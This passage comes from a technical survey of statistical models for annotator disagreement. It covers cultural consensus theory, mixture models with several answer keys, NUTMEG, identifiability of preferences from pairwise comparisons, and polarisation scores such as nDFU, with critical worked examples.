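Estimated competences vary even when everyone is equally competent. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) credits this finding to Weller, one of the method's inventors. To address it, the paper provides a test of the hypothesis that there are no real differences in competence, with cut-offs for datasets with different characteristics.

If all 41 students had a competence of 0.5, luck on 40 true/false questions would still give the competences calculated from their scores a standard deviation of about 0.14. The observed standard deviation was 0.19, so luck could account for roughly half the variance. Removing the students who appear least competent would therefore partly select for bad luck. Even if the test rejects equal competence, the low scorers may know less or may hold a different standard.

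### Predicting the answers instead

Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, offer an alternative to the eigenvalue ratio. They measure how much better the estimated key and competences predict people's answers than guessing does. For example, if guessing gets 50 of 100 answers wrong and the key and competences get 25 wrong, the error falls by half.

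This number is easier to interpret than a ratio of eigenvalues, but researchers still have to decide how large a reduction is enough. A large reduction can also hide a second key. In the example with 20 annotators on each side, the majority's key predicts all of the majority's answers and 80% of the minority's. Overall accuracy is 90%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, so the error falls by 80%. The remaining errors are more informative than the overall score because they all concern the same 20 comments and come from the same 20 people.

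### Mixtures of several keys

When the consensus criteria fail, the original method can't distinguish a group in which everyone has a different view from one with a few subgroups whose members agree. Mueller and Veinott address this with a mixture model, in which each annotator belongs to one of several unobserved subgroups and each subgroup has its own answer key. Computer scientists have built related models for crowdsourced labels.

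Mueller and Veinott fit the model with the EM algorithm, which alternates between working out each group's most likely answers and moving people to the group that best explains their answers. They do this for one group, two groups and so on, and choose the number of groups with the lowest BIC.

The model has two versions. One gives each group a probability of answering "yes" to each question. The other, called the strong consensus model, gives each group a definite answer to each question and assumes that members depart from it at a small fixed rate, usually about 5%. The second version suits positions people have thought through, but the researcher has to choose the rate. If annotators make mistakes 20% of the time, a model that assumes 5% may add groups to account for the extra mistakes.

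Their first example was 19 votes in the US Senate that were of interest to trade unions. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, far above three, but more than half of the senators had negative competences. Two opposite keys produce only one large eigenvalue, because each is the mirror image of the other. The mixture model, with a departure rate of 5%, found four groups:

| Group | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
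|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate Democrats | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate Republicans | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| Conservative Republicans | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The model had no information about party, so this is good evidence that it can find real camps. It's also an easy case, since senators seldom vote by mistake.

Mueller and Veinott also reanalysed the Guatemalan interviews, using the version with probabilities. They again found one key for contagion, but two for hot and cold remedies, where Romney and colleagues had found no coherent beliefs. The two groups of women largely agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. On those 14, one group tended to assign hot remedies to contagious diseases and cold remedies to the rest, and the other did the reverse. The correlation between contagion and a hot remedy was 0.79 in the first group and −0.85 in the second.

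The two correlations are less independent than they look, because Mueller and Veinott chose these 14 diseases for the groups' different answers. If one group's answers correlate with contagion, the opposite answers will correlate with it in the other direction. The wording could also have contributed. A woman who reported whether the disease was hot, rather than its remedy, would give reversed answers if she believed that remedies should oppose diseases. The groups' agreement on the other 13 diseases is evidence against a complete misreading, but not against confusion about some diseases. Group membership was also related to age and number of children, which Mueller and Veinott suggest could reflect experience. The two keys could therefore reflect two traditions or different amounts of knowledge.

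In their third example, managers disagreed systematically about a question with a factual answer, and one group was better informed. Each of 21 managers at a company had reported who among them went to whom for advice. The mixture model found two answer keys. About two thirds of the managers, mostly on the edges of the network, thought people sought advice from a few senior figures. The other third, who tended to be more central, thought advice flowed much more evenly. Mueller and Veinott compared both pictures with a network built from each manager's reports about their own relationships, and found that the minority's was fairly accurate.

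### Checking the number of keys against simulated data

Anders and Batchelder developed a model with several keys for yes/no answers in 2012 and one for ordered categories in 2013. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extend the approach to ratings on a continuous scale. Annotator $i$ perceives item $k$ at the value in their group's key, $T_{ik}$, plus some error, and then reports

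$$X_{ik}=a_i\,(T_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ik})+b_i$$

The shift $b_i$ moves all of an annotator's ratings up or down, and the scale $a_i$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. Two annotators who differ only in harshness can therefore share an answer key in this model. The size of the error depends on the annotator's competence and the item's difficulty.

The researchers choose the number of keys with the help of the correlations between annotators. For annotators $i$ and $j$, the model implies

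$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\rho(X_i,T_i)\,\rho(X_j,T_j)\,\rho(T_i,T_j)$$

The first two terms measure how closely each person follows their own group's key, and the third is the correlation between the two keys. If everyone has the same key, the third term is always 1 and the correlation matrix has one large eigenvalue. Additional keys usually produce additional large eigenvalues.

Researchers first plot the eigenvalues of the real data from largest to smallest and count how many stand out. They then fit the model with several numbers of keys close to that count, generate 500 artificial datasets from each fit and plot their eigenvalues too. They choose the smallest number of keys that reproduces the real pattern. This is a posterior predictive check, but researchers judge the match by eye, so it has no fixed error rate. Unlike the three-to-one rule, it takes the size of the dataset into account.

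Anders and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated ratings of 30 items by three groups of 20 annotators, each group with its own key. Models with one or two keys did not reproduce all the large eigenvalues, while models with three or four did. The four-key model left its fourth group empty, and the three-key model put all 60 annotators in the right group. In other simulations with 30 items, the model recovered groups of only six members.

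These conditions are favourable because the simulated keys were unrelated and the data came from the same kind of model that the researchers fitted. Anders and colleagues warn that an extra key may not produce its own large eigenvalue if it closely resembles another key or if few people hold it. A minority that differs from the majority on 20 of 100 comments could therefore be hard to detect, especially if it is small. The procedure can also indicate a single key in real data. When 18 students estimated the probability of 30 future events, one eigenvalue stood out, and the researchers proceeded with a single-key model.

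### Letting the data set the number

Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, extend this model with a Dirichlet process, a prior that in principle allows an unlimited number of groups. They use the data to estimate how many groups have members, instead of fitting each number of keys separately, but cap the number of groups to keep the computation manageable. They also replace each key's list of answers with a formula that predicts a group's rating from a neural network's numerical description of the item. The model can therefore predict ratings of items that nobody has rated.

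A model that allows several answer keys was fitted to 40 datasets, most of which were ratings of computer-generated faces. The others covered leadership, jokes, healthy food and risk. The fitted model had more than one key in every dataset, with an average of 4.82. Allowing several keys raised the average R², the share of variation that the model explains, from 0.33 to 0.41.

The finding that none of the 40 datasets has a single key is weaker than it sounds, because a key counts even if only one annotator holds it. For ratings of how old a face looks, the model found two keys, but the reported spread of annotators implies that well under 1% held the second. For jokes, it found 12 keys, but R² was 0.27 with either one key or several. R² improved most for ratings of whether a face had long hair, from 0.26 with one key to 0.55 with seven. For leadership, it rose only from 0.31 with one key to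 0.35 with seven. One would expect people to disagree more about what makes a good leader than about who has long hair, so some of the hair groups may consist of people who used the scale carelessly or backwards. The ratings alone can't confirm this.

Gürkan and Suchow found that demographic characteristics gave no clear insight into the leadership groups. They also refitted the leadership model, holding one feature constant at a time. The full model had six answer keys in this comparison, one fewer than in the main results.

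| Version of the model | R² | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 6 |
| Same scale use for everyone | 0.31 | 1 |
| Same shift for everyone | 0.25 | 2 |
| Same difficulty for every item | 0.24 | 8 |
| Same competence for everyone | 0.23 | 10 |

When the model left out differences in competence, the number of keys rose from six to ten, as one would expect if some of the extra groups reflected those differences. Leaving out differences in how widely people spread their ratings gave all the annotators one key, and R² fell only slightly. The number of keys found in the same ratings of leaders can therefore depend on which other differences between annotators and between items the model includes.

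## Models that give each group of annotators its own truth

Computer scientists have built models for crowdsourced labels that give each group of annotators its own answer key, much like the mixture models in cultural consensus analysis. Some infer the groups from the labels, while others use known characteristics of the annotators, such as age or education.

### Groups inferred from who agrees with whom

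*Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Tian and Zhu, 2012) scores annotators by how many other people gave similar answers. It uses no answer key, to avoid marking down reasonable minority views.

Their method treats a batch of related questions as one task. For example, an annotator marks which of 12 photographs show a sky, so the answer is a list of 12 yeses and noes. The closer two annotators' lists are, the more likely the two people are to belong to the same group. If $D$ is the squared distance between the lists, the probability is

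$$\frac{1}{1+e^{aD+b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the task. Adding up one annotator's probabilities over everybody gives the expected size of that annotator's group. Nobody has to decide how many groups there are or who is in each.

The model then splits the group size $z_{ij}$ of annotator $i$ on task $j$ into two factors:

$$z_{ij}\approx\lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the annotator's reliability and $\mu_j$ is the task's clarity. This is a rank-one pattern like the one in the covariance test. The model assumes that people who agree with many others on most tasks are reliable, and that a task is clear if its answers form a few tight groups and confusing if they form many small ones.

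Tian and Zhu gave nine tasks to 402 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The model scored the tasks as follows:

| Task | Clarity |
|---|---|
| Count 5 people | 69.4 |
| Mark the photographs that show a sky | 52.3 |
| Mark the photographs that show a building | 52.0 |
| Count 8 animals huddled together | 34.8 |
| Mark the photographs that show a computer | 28.1 |
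| Count 65 small human-shaped figures | 13.9 |
| Pick the 6 most beautiful of 12 photographs, first set | 12.4 |
| Pick the 6 most beautiful of 12 photographs, second set | 11.8 |
| Count 27 apples, some of them hidden by branches | 10.2 |

The apple-counting and beautiful-photograph tasks have almost the same score, although the number of apples is a fact and beauty is a matter of taste. Tian and Zhu describe a task with many small groups as "complicated, confusing and subjective", which does not distinguish between difficulty, ambiguity and pluralism. People can fully understand the instruction to pick their six favourite photographs and still pick different ones. There are 924 ways to choose 6 photographs from 12, so groups would be small even if everyone had settled tastes.

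The second assumption can also fail in the other direction. Tian and Zhu point out that a confusing question with only a few possible answers can't produce many groups, which is why they combine questions into larger tasks. If a hundred people all guess on a single yes/no question, they form two groups of about fifty, and the question looks clear.

Tian and Zhu accept that the first assumption fails if annotators cheat together or a task misleads most of them. The assumption also penalises honest minorities. Suppose a hundred annotators split 60 to 40 in the same way on every task. Their group sizes fit the product formula exactly, and each of the forty is rated two thirds as reliable as each of the sixty. They get this rating whether they hold a lenient standard or press "no" every time. The method is better at finding annotators who answer at random, because few others will match their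 answers.

When Tian and Zhu estimated annotators' reliability from the five photograph tasks alone, the most reliable annotators usually gave more consistent counts on the other four tasks than the least reliable ones. The five most reliable annotators' average counts on those four tasks were 65, 5, 8 and 26, against true values of 65, 5, 8 and 27. The averages for all 402 people were 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9.

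The product formula left a residual of 27% of the overall size of the table of group sizes, which Tian and Zhu take as support for the model. The support is weaker than this figure suggests, because any table of positive numbers has a large rank-one part. Even a table of the same shape filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 would leave a residual of just under 50%.

The groups formed for different reasons. Some people counted zero humans in the picture with 65 figures, presumably because they didn't think drawings were humans. In the sky task, many people either said that space seen from the Moon was not sky or accepted the glowing ceiling of an ice cave as sky. The Moon answer depends on what "sky" means, while the ice cave answer looks like a mistake about the photograph, and group sizes don't reveal this difference.

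Items can also have hidden structure. In a later paper, *Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling*, Tian and Zhu (the same Zhu, but a different Tian) sort items into classes finer than the labels. They asked annotators whether photographs of two kinds of peach and two other species showed peach flowers. An annotator may recognise mountain peach almost every time but have to guess at flowering peach. If several annotators share this gap, they will disagree with everyone else on the same photographs, much as a group with its own truth would, even though each flower has one correct label. On simulated data with this kind of structure, the model got 3.75% of the labels wrong, compared with 12.5% for Dawid–Skene.

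### How a Dirichlet process forms groups

Tian and Zhu use a Dirichlet process for each task so that the number of groups isn't fixed in advance. Gürkan and Suchow used the same kind of prior for answer keys.

Mignemi, Calcagnì and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis*, describe the process as a rule for adding annotators one at a time. If $n$ annotators are already in groups, and group $c$ has $r_c$ members, the next annotator joins group $c$ or starts a new group with probabilities

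$$\frac{r_c}{\alpha+n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+n}$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$ and the first nine annotators form groups of six and three. Before the model sees any labels, the tenth annotator has a 60% chance of joining the larger group, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one, and a 10% chance of starting a new group. After seeing the labels, the model becomes more likely to group annotators who answer alike.

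The choice of $\alpha$ matters when researchers want to know whether there is more than one group. For 100 annotators and $\alpha=1$, the rule produces about five groups on average, and the probability that everyone is in the same group is only 1%. With $\alpha=0.1$, that probability is 60%. Enough informative labels can override either prior. But with few labels per person, a finding of several groups may largely reflect the prior, so researchers should report how many groups the prior alone would give.

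Mignemi and colleagues apply the process to teachers who mark essays. Large differences between teachers could mean there are two camps, one strict and one generous, or a single population whose marks vary widely. The researchers propose an index of how far apart the groups are, which is high for two tight camps and low for one broad spread. The distinction is useful, but the camps in their model differ in how high they tend to mark, not in which essays they consider better. In the main version of the model, each essay also has only one marker, so teachers in the strict camp may just have received weaker essays, unless the essays were assigned at random or the model includes the features that made them weaker.

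### Groups known in advance

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, start from groups that the researcher defines. Their model changes one thing in MACE: each group has its own true label for each item. It assumes that labels arise in this way:

1. For each item, every group receives a true label at random, with all labels equally likely.
2. Each annotator $i$ pays attention to the item with probability $c_i$.
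3. An attentive annotator gives the true label of their own group.
4. An inattentive annotator draws a label from a personal guessing pattern.

The model estimates each group's answer key together with each annotator's competence and guessing pattern. It has no term for item difficulty and assumes that all attentive members of a group have the same opinion.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew each group's real answers. They created 150 annotators, with 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so an annotator labelled about 17 items on average. They varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed from none to all, and the average rate of random answers from 0 to 25%.

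Majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other single-truth models got more of the minority's answers wrong as disagreement between the groups increased. NUTMEG still recovered most of the minority's answers and lost little accuracy on the majority's. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

The simulation favours NUTMEG because the data follow almost exactly the rules that the model assumes, and the model is given each annotator's group. The two correlations are also averages over all the simulated datasets, including those in which the groups disagree on every item. The gap between the correlations would probably be smaller in a dataset where the groups disagree on one item in ten.

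### How many labels a minority needs

In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of the items and 10% of the answers were random. NUTMEG needed five labels per item to recover 92% of the minority's answers when the minority made up 30% of the annotators, and more than 15 when it made up 10%.

Most of this difference comes from items that no minority member labels. If annotators are assigned at random and the minority makes up 30% of them, an item with five labels has a 17% chance of receiving none from the minority. For a 10% minority, the chance is still 21% with 15 labels. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend ensuring that each group labels enough items, which is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone.

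The groups agreed on 80% of the items, so someone who knew the majority's answers could copy them and be right about the minority 80% of the time. NUTMEG's 92% is 12 percentage points above that baseline.

### Why NUTMEG finds disagreement that isn't there

NUTMEG overestimates disagreement between groups when true disagreement is rare, and underestimates it when true disagreement is very common. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a few unexpected labels have more effect near these extremes, and that random answers add more such labels.

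The model's first step also suggests a reason. It draws each group's true label separately, so before it is fitted to data, the model gives two groups a 50% chance of disagreeing on any yes/no item. This means that, in the model, the majority's labels on an item provide no information about the minority's answer to it. In the first simulation, an expected 41% of items have exactly one label from the minority, and NUTMEG has to treat that label as the minority's view. Suppose the groups agree on everything and a quarter of answers are random. Half of the random answers will be correct by luck, so the lone label will be wrong on one in eight of these items. On those items, NUTMEG will report a disagreement that doesn't exist.

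For this reason, a positive estimate of disagreement from NUTMEG is evidence against a single truth only if it is larger than the model would produce when the groups share one truth. Researchers can estimate that level with a parametric bootstrap, by simulating labels from a single-truth model and fitting NUTMEG to them. They can also shuffle the group names among the annotators and refit the model many times. If the real groups show no more disagreement than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that group membership matters. If they show more, membership is related to the labels, but stable groups can differ for reasons other than holding different truths.

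### Politeness and offensiveness

Ivey and colleagues also tried NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from POPQUORN, a dataset that records annotators' gender, age, race and education. They trained language models on the estimated labels, with a separate output for each demographic group, and measured how closely the outputs matched the spread of labels from new annotators in the same groups.

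For politeness, the models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the raw labels. The choice of training labels made no significant difference for offensiveness.

The politeness result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of group truths. The models trained on majority votes and MACE's labels had one output for everybody, so they couldn't represent a difference between groups. A closer comparison would be with a model that has a separate output for each group, trained on the majority vote within that group.

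The offensiveness result is not evidence for a single truth, because a model with known groups can only find disagreements between those groups. When it finds none, there may still be several standards within each group. Ivey and colleagues read through the examples and found most of them highly subjective. Some annotators might object to an encouraging remark because it contains a swear word, and others might excuse an unkind one as sarcasm. Ivey and colleagues explain the result by saying that opinions on such remarks don't follow demographic lines.

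### Comparing one key with several

Researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion to choose between one key and several. For a model with $p$ parameters and likelihood $L$, fitted to $n$ observations, it is

$$p\ln n-2\ln L$$

so a second key wins only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for its extra parameters.

Suppose 15 annotators from the majority and 10 from the stricter minority label the same 100 comments, and each applies their group's standard without error. With one key, the Dawid–Skene model has to assign each minority annotator a 40% error rate on the 50 harmless comments, which makes $-2\ln L$ 673 higher than with two keys. The second key adds 100 parameters if every entry in it counts as one.

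If $n$ is the number of annotators, 25, the penalty for these is 322 and the model with two keys scores better. If $n$ is the number of labels, 2,500, the penalty is 782 and the model with one key does. The result depends on what we count as an observation, even though these labels have no noise.

Predicting held-out labels avoids this choice. On a harmless comment, the one-key model gives a minority member's held-out label a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, while the two-key model gives it one close to 1. But the two-key model can do this only if another member of the minority has labelled the same comment. With five labels per comment and a minority of 20%, only 26% of comments would have two or more minority labels, so held-out labels could not test most of the minority's key.

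The result also depends on which single-truth model is used for comparison. If a model with two answer keys beats plain Dawid–Skene but not a model with one key and item difficulty, the second key may be capturing differences in difficulty.

### One comparison per person

Models that infer groups usually need several labels from each person, which preference datasets for chatbots often don't provide. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically don't keep a record of who made which choice.

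Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, examine what can be learned from such data. They describe each response by a list of features, such as its length and politeness, and each person by a list of weights, $\beta$, on those features. A person comparing two responses prefers the first with probability $\operatorname{logistic}(\beta\cdot d)$, where $d$ is the first response's features minus the second's. The distribution of weights in the population is identifiable if no other distribution gives the same choice probabilities for every possible pair of responses.

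With one comparison per person, the distribution is not identifiable, no matter how many people take part. The proof needs only one example. Suppose half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has the opposite weights, $-\beta$. The share who prefer the first response is

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{logistic}(\beta\cdot d)+\tfrac12\operatorname{logistic}(-\beta\cdot d)=\tfrac12$$

for every pair, because the two logistic terms always add up to 1. A population divided over length therefore gives the same data as a population divided over politeness, and so does a population in which everyone tosses a coin.

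Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out how much a single anonymous vote leaves open. Code the two choices as +1 and −1, and let $\mu$ be the average choice, $\tau$ the variance between people's own average choices, and $\alpha$ the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it. They assume that people with no preference choose at random when the form makes them choose. The vote determines $\mu$, but any values that satisfy

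$$0\le\alpha\le 1-|\mu|\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

fit it equally well. For a vote of 60 to 40, $\mu$ is 0.2. The lasting disagreement $\tau$ can then be anything from 0, where everyone has the same 60% chance of picking the first response, to 0.96, where sixty people always pick it and forty never do. Up to 80% of the answers could also come from people who had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no test on such data can distinguish two of these possibilities better than a coin toss in the worst case. They add that even lasting disagreement need not be meaningful pluralism.

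### Three options or two comparisons

One remedy is to offer three responses instead of two. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a theorem from econometrics that one choice per person among three options is enough to identify the distribution of weights. The theorem requires the features to vary freely, the weights to be independent of which responses people see, and the distribution of weights not to have extremely heavy tails.

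Choices among three responses can show a split in preferences that pairwise votes miss. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response are equally spaced in length and otherwise alike. Half the population likes length and the other half dislikes it, with weights of 2 and −2 per step. Any two of the responses split the vote evenly, as they would if nobody cared about length. But when people choose among all three, 44% pick the short one, 44% the long one and 12% the medium one, instead of a third each. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) also proves that correlations between preferences can be identified from choices of the best of three but not from pairwise comparisons.

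Using triples instead of pairs brought a modest practical gain in a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues. They simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each person make one choice. A method that inferred the groups from pairs predicted the two opposite personalities' preferences correctly 52% and 55% of the time. With triples, it was right 58% of the time for both. Models trained on plentiful data from the known groups reached 76% and 77%.

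The other remedy is to ask each person two questions and keep the two answers together. The joint answers supply the missing information, as they did for the hundred annotators who judged two comments. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of preferences, if preferences are linear in the features and researchers can create comparisons that vary the features in any direction. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that no finite number of pairwise comparisons per person is enough, but their proof covers only the case of one comparison.

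Identifying the distribution is much easier than learning what each person wants. Chidambaram and colleagues show that working out one person's weights takes at least as many different comparisons as there are features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B, a language model of moderate size. Two comparisons per person identify the distribution only in principle. Ge and colleagues find that estimating its finer details this way takes more people than it would if each person answered more questions.

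More answers per person don't guarantee that group models will predict much better, even when the groups are real. In another simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to generate people who each answered 32 questions. On average across the four countries, models for inferred groups predicted 73.5% of preferences correctly, compared with 73.0% for a single model for everyone. Models trained with each person's country known reached only 74.0%. A small improvement on held-out preferences is therefore weak evidence that everyone shares one standard.

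Finding two groups with opposite preferences does not settle whether both are legitimate. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which everyone shares one scale of quality and each person has a reliability, which multiplies the difference in quality between two responses. A person with a reliability of −1 makes exactly the same choices as a fully reliable person with the opposite taste. The same choices can therefore be counted as errors or as preferences, and no number of comparisons can show which is right.

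## Split ratings on a single item: ambiguity or opposed groups

Models that infer groups rely on each annotator's answers to many items. When enough people have rated a single item, researchers can also look at how those ratings are distributed. Error around one true value should produce one peak near that value. Two peaks suggest that annotators were aiming at two different values.

### One peak or two

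*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) reports an early large test of this kind. Fifty people judged each of 500 sentence pairs from five datasets. Annotators assumed the first sentence was true and rated how likely the second was to be true, using a slider from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). Because people use sliders differently, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski rescaled each person's ratings within each batch of 20 pairs.

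For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single normal distribution, whose centre would be the true answer and whose width would reflect how hard the pair was. The other was a mixture of normal distributions, with the number of components chosen to suit the data. They then compared the probability each model gave the ten held-out ratings. A component that captured only chance variation would tend to lower the mixture's probability.

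For most pairs, the mixture did no better than the single distribution. But for 20% of pairs, a second component had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra components generally improved the predictions. Few pairs had more than two sizeable components. On one pair, annotators clearly split over whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

Careless annotators could also have caused splits, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared each person's ratings with other people's ratings of the same pairs. They removed 14 of the 509 annotators for unusually low correlations, and 37 more who had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Putting the 37 back didn't change the overall conclusions, but the researchers don't report the same check for the 14. A filter based on agreement can remove careful annotators who disagree with the rest and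 miss people who are careless only on the hard pairs.

A mixture can also have two components but only one peak. Two normal distributions of equal weight and width merge into one peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. If most people rate carefully and the rest click at random, the mixture may fit a narrow component to the careful raters and a broad one with the same centre to the others. The 20% is therefore the share of pairs for which a single bell curve was too simple, and the share with two opposed answers may be smaller.

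The 2019 study recorded people's slider ratings but not their reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues later collected annotators' explanations on the same kind of task and checked which labels the annotators still defended. Other researchers developed a score for split ratings and a way to link it to annotators' backgrounds.

### A score for split ratings

Pavlopoulos and Likas (2024), in *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language*, introduced the normalised distance from unimodality, or nDFU. It applies to ordered ratings, such as a scale from 1 to 5. Let $f_k$ be the share of annotators who gave rating $k$, and let $m$ be the most common rating. If there is only one peak, the shares never rise as we move away from $m$. The score is the largest rise between neighbouring ratings, divided by the height of the main peak:

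$$\text{nDFU}=\frac{1}{f_m}\max\left(0,\ \max_{k>m}(f_k-f_{k-1}),\ \max_{k<m}(f_k-f_{k+1})\right)$$

Suppose 100 annotators rate an item from 1 to 5, with counts of 50, 10, 0, 0 and 40. The largest rise is 40, so the score is 0.8. If the 40 annotators who gave a 5 were instead split evenly between 4 and 5, the score would fall to 0.4, even though the second group would be just as large.

Pavlopoulos and Likas found a correlation of 0.90 between nDFU and the average judgement of 60 polarisation researchers across 15 distributions of opinion. However, nDFU is no use for yes/no labels. A histogram with only two bars can't fall and then rise again, so every vote scores zero, including a 60/40 split.

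It is also unreliable when an item has few ratings. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of a population would choose ratings 1 to 5, a distribution with a single peak. Ratings from five annotators drawn at random from this population will score above zero 39% of the time, compared with 65% for ratings from five people clicking at random. Many datasets have only about five ratings per item, so a positive score on one of those items is weak evidence of a real split.

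### Attributing a split to groups of annotators

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, examine whether splits follow characteristics such as gender and ethnicity. If men and women disagree with each other but agree among themselves, separating their ratings should remove the second peak. Small groups can have high or low scores by chance, so the method compares them with random groups of the same size:

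1. Keep the items that have an nDFU above a chosen cut-off and ratings from more than one group.
2. Calculate the nDFU of each item using only the ratings from the group of interest.
3. Divide the item's annotators at random into groups of the same sizes as the real ones, many times over, and calculate the average nDFU.
4. Average the results of steps 2 and 3 over all the items, which gives $P_{\text{group}}$ and $P_{\text{random}}$.

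The final measure, which they call apunim, is

$$\frac{P_{\text{group}}-P_{\text{random}}}{1-P_{\text{random}}}$$

The method scores each item before averaging because groups can disagree in opposite directions on different items. If men find only the first of two comments toxic and women find only the second toxic, each group looks split when we pool its ratings of both.

The paper's interpretation of this measure conflicts with the formula. In one example, a misogynistic comment has an nDFU of 0.62 among all annotators, 0.10 among women and 0.37 among men. If random groups also averaged 0.62, the formula would give −1.37 for women and −0.66 for men. Groups that are united internally but opposed to each other therefore get negative values, whereas Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos take positive values to mean that a group disagrees with the others.

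They applied the measure to the two parts of DICES, the collection of rated conversations with AI systems, and to two sets of online comments, Sap and Kumar, with five or six ratings per comment. These are some of the statistically significant results, sorted by what the formula implies:

| Dataset | More split than random groups | More united than random groups |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Asian (0.066) | Black (−0.043) |
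| DICES-990 | Black (0.091), Generation Z (0.063), men (0.028) | Latino (−0.133), white (−0.120), women (−0.025) |
| Sap | Men (0.091) | Women (−0.244) |
| Kumar | Transgender (0.532), Black (0.207), bisexual (0.164) | Not religious (−0.107), not a parent (−0.059) |

The results don't fully support Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos's conclusion that ethnicity and gender are consistent causes of polarisation. The value for Black annotators is negative in one part of DICES and positive in the other, so the effect changes direction however we interpret the sign. Gender was significant in DICES-990 and Sap but not in DICES-350 or Kumar. The largest value, for transgender annotators, is based on 31 ratings.

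The significance test may also be too lenient. As the paper describes it, a t-test compares the real value with the mean of 100 values from random groupings. The standard error of that mean is a tenth of the standard deviation of the individual values, so about 84% of random groupings would also differ significantly from the mean, before any correction for multiple tests. A permutation test would avoid this by counting how many random groupings give a value as extreme as the real one. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried one but found that it took too much computing time.

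### Splits that no grouping explains

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also report that most items have some "inherent polarization", which no division of the annotators can explain. To measure it, they look for the subset of at least three annotators with the lowest nDFU. If that subset still scores above zero, they count the remaining polarisation as inherent.

With many annotators, this measure will be zero whatever caused the ratings. Three identical ratings have an nDFU of zero, and on a five-point scale any eleven annotators must include three who gave the same rating. The conversations in DICES have about 70 to 120 ratings each, so each contains three matching ratings even if everyone rated at random. A zero therefore doesn't show that any meaningful group explains the split.

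With few annotators, a positive value doesn't rule out groups either. Suppose five people give the ratings 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5. Every subset of three or more contains a gap, so the measure is above zero. Yet three groups would fully explain the ratings, with two people who say 1, two who say 3 and one who says 5. The measure can't detect these groups because each has fewer than three members.

### Why two peaks don't settle the cause

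Even two clear peaks from thousands of annotators leave the main question open. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the distributions around the two peaks, the ratings follow

$$w\,g_1(x)+(1-w)\,g_2(x)$$

The weight $w$ can be either the share of people who hold the first view or the probability that any one person reads the item the first way on a given occasion. Both give the same distribution of ratings, so no test can distinguish them if each person has rated the item only once. Repeated answers from the same people can help, as can their answers to other items. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set this issue aside because they studied disagreement between people, not each person's uncertainty.

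Error can also produce two peaks. If a trick question misleads 40% of annotators into the same wrong answer, their ratings cluster around it.

A single peak also does not show that everyone shares a standard. Suppose people differ in how severely they judge insults, with most near the average and a few at either extreme. Their ratings of a comment will form one broad peak, even if each person would give the same rating every time.

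### A new label at every viewing

Some models represent ambiguity directly. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov, 2019) replaces an item's true label with a probability for each label, as Li and colleagues do. Each time an annotator looks at the item, the model draws a label from this distribution, and the annotator reports that label, possibly with an error.

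Let $y_{ij}$ be annotator $i$'s label for item $j$, and let $P_i(y_{ij}\mid k)$ be the probability of that label when the underlying label is $k$. In a single-truth model, the probability of all the labels for one item is

$$\sum_k p_k\prod_i P_i(y_{ij}\mid k)$$

If $u_{jk}$ is the item's own probability for label $k$, the new model gives

$$\prod_i\sum_k u_{jk}\,P_i(y_{ij}\mid k)$$

The sum over underlying labels has moved inside the product, so each annotator can now be responding to a different one.

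Fedorova and colleagues give an example in which 210 annotators, each with an accuracy of 0.8, vote 110 to 100. A single-truth model puts the odds in favour of the majority's label at more than a million to one. The new model estimates that the item produces that label 54% of the time. In general, if a share $s$ of annotators say yes and each has accuracy $a$, the estimate is

$$\frac{s-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

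as long as this lies between 0 and 1.

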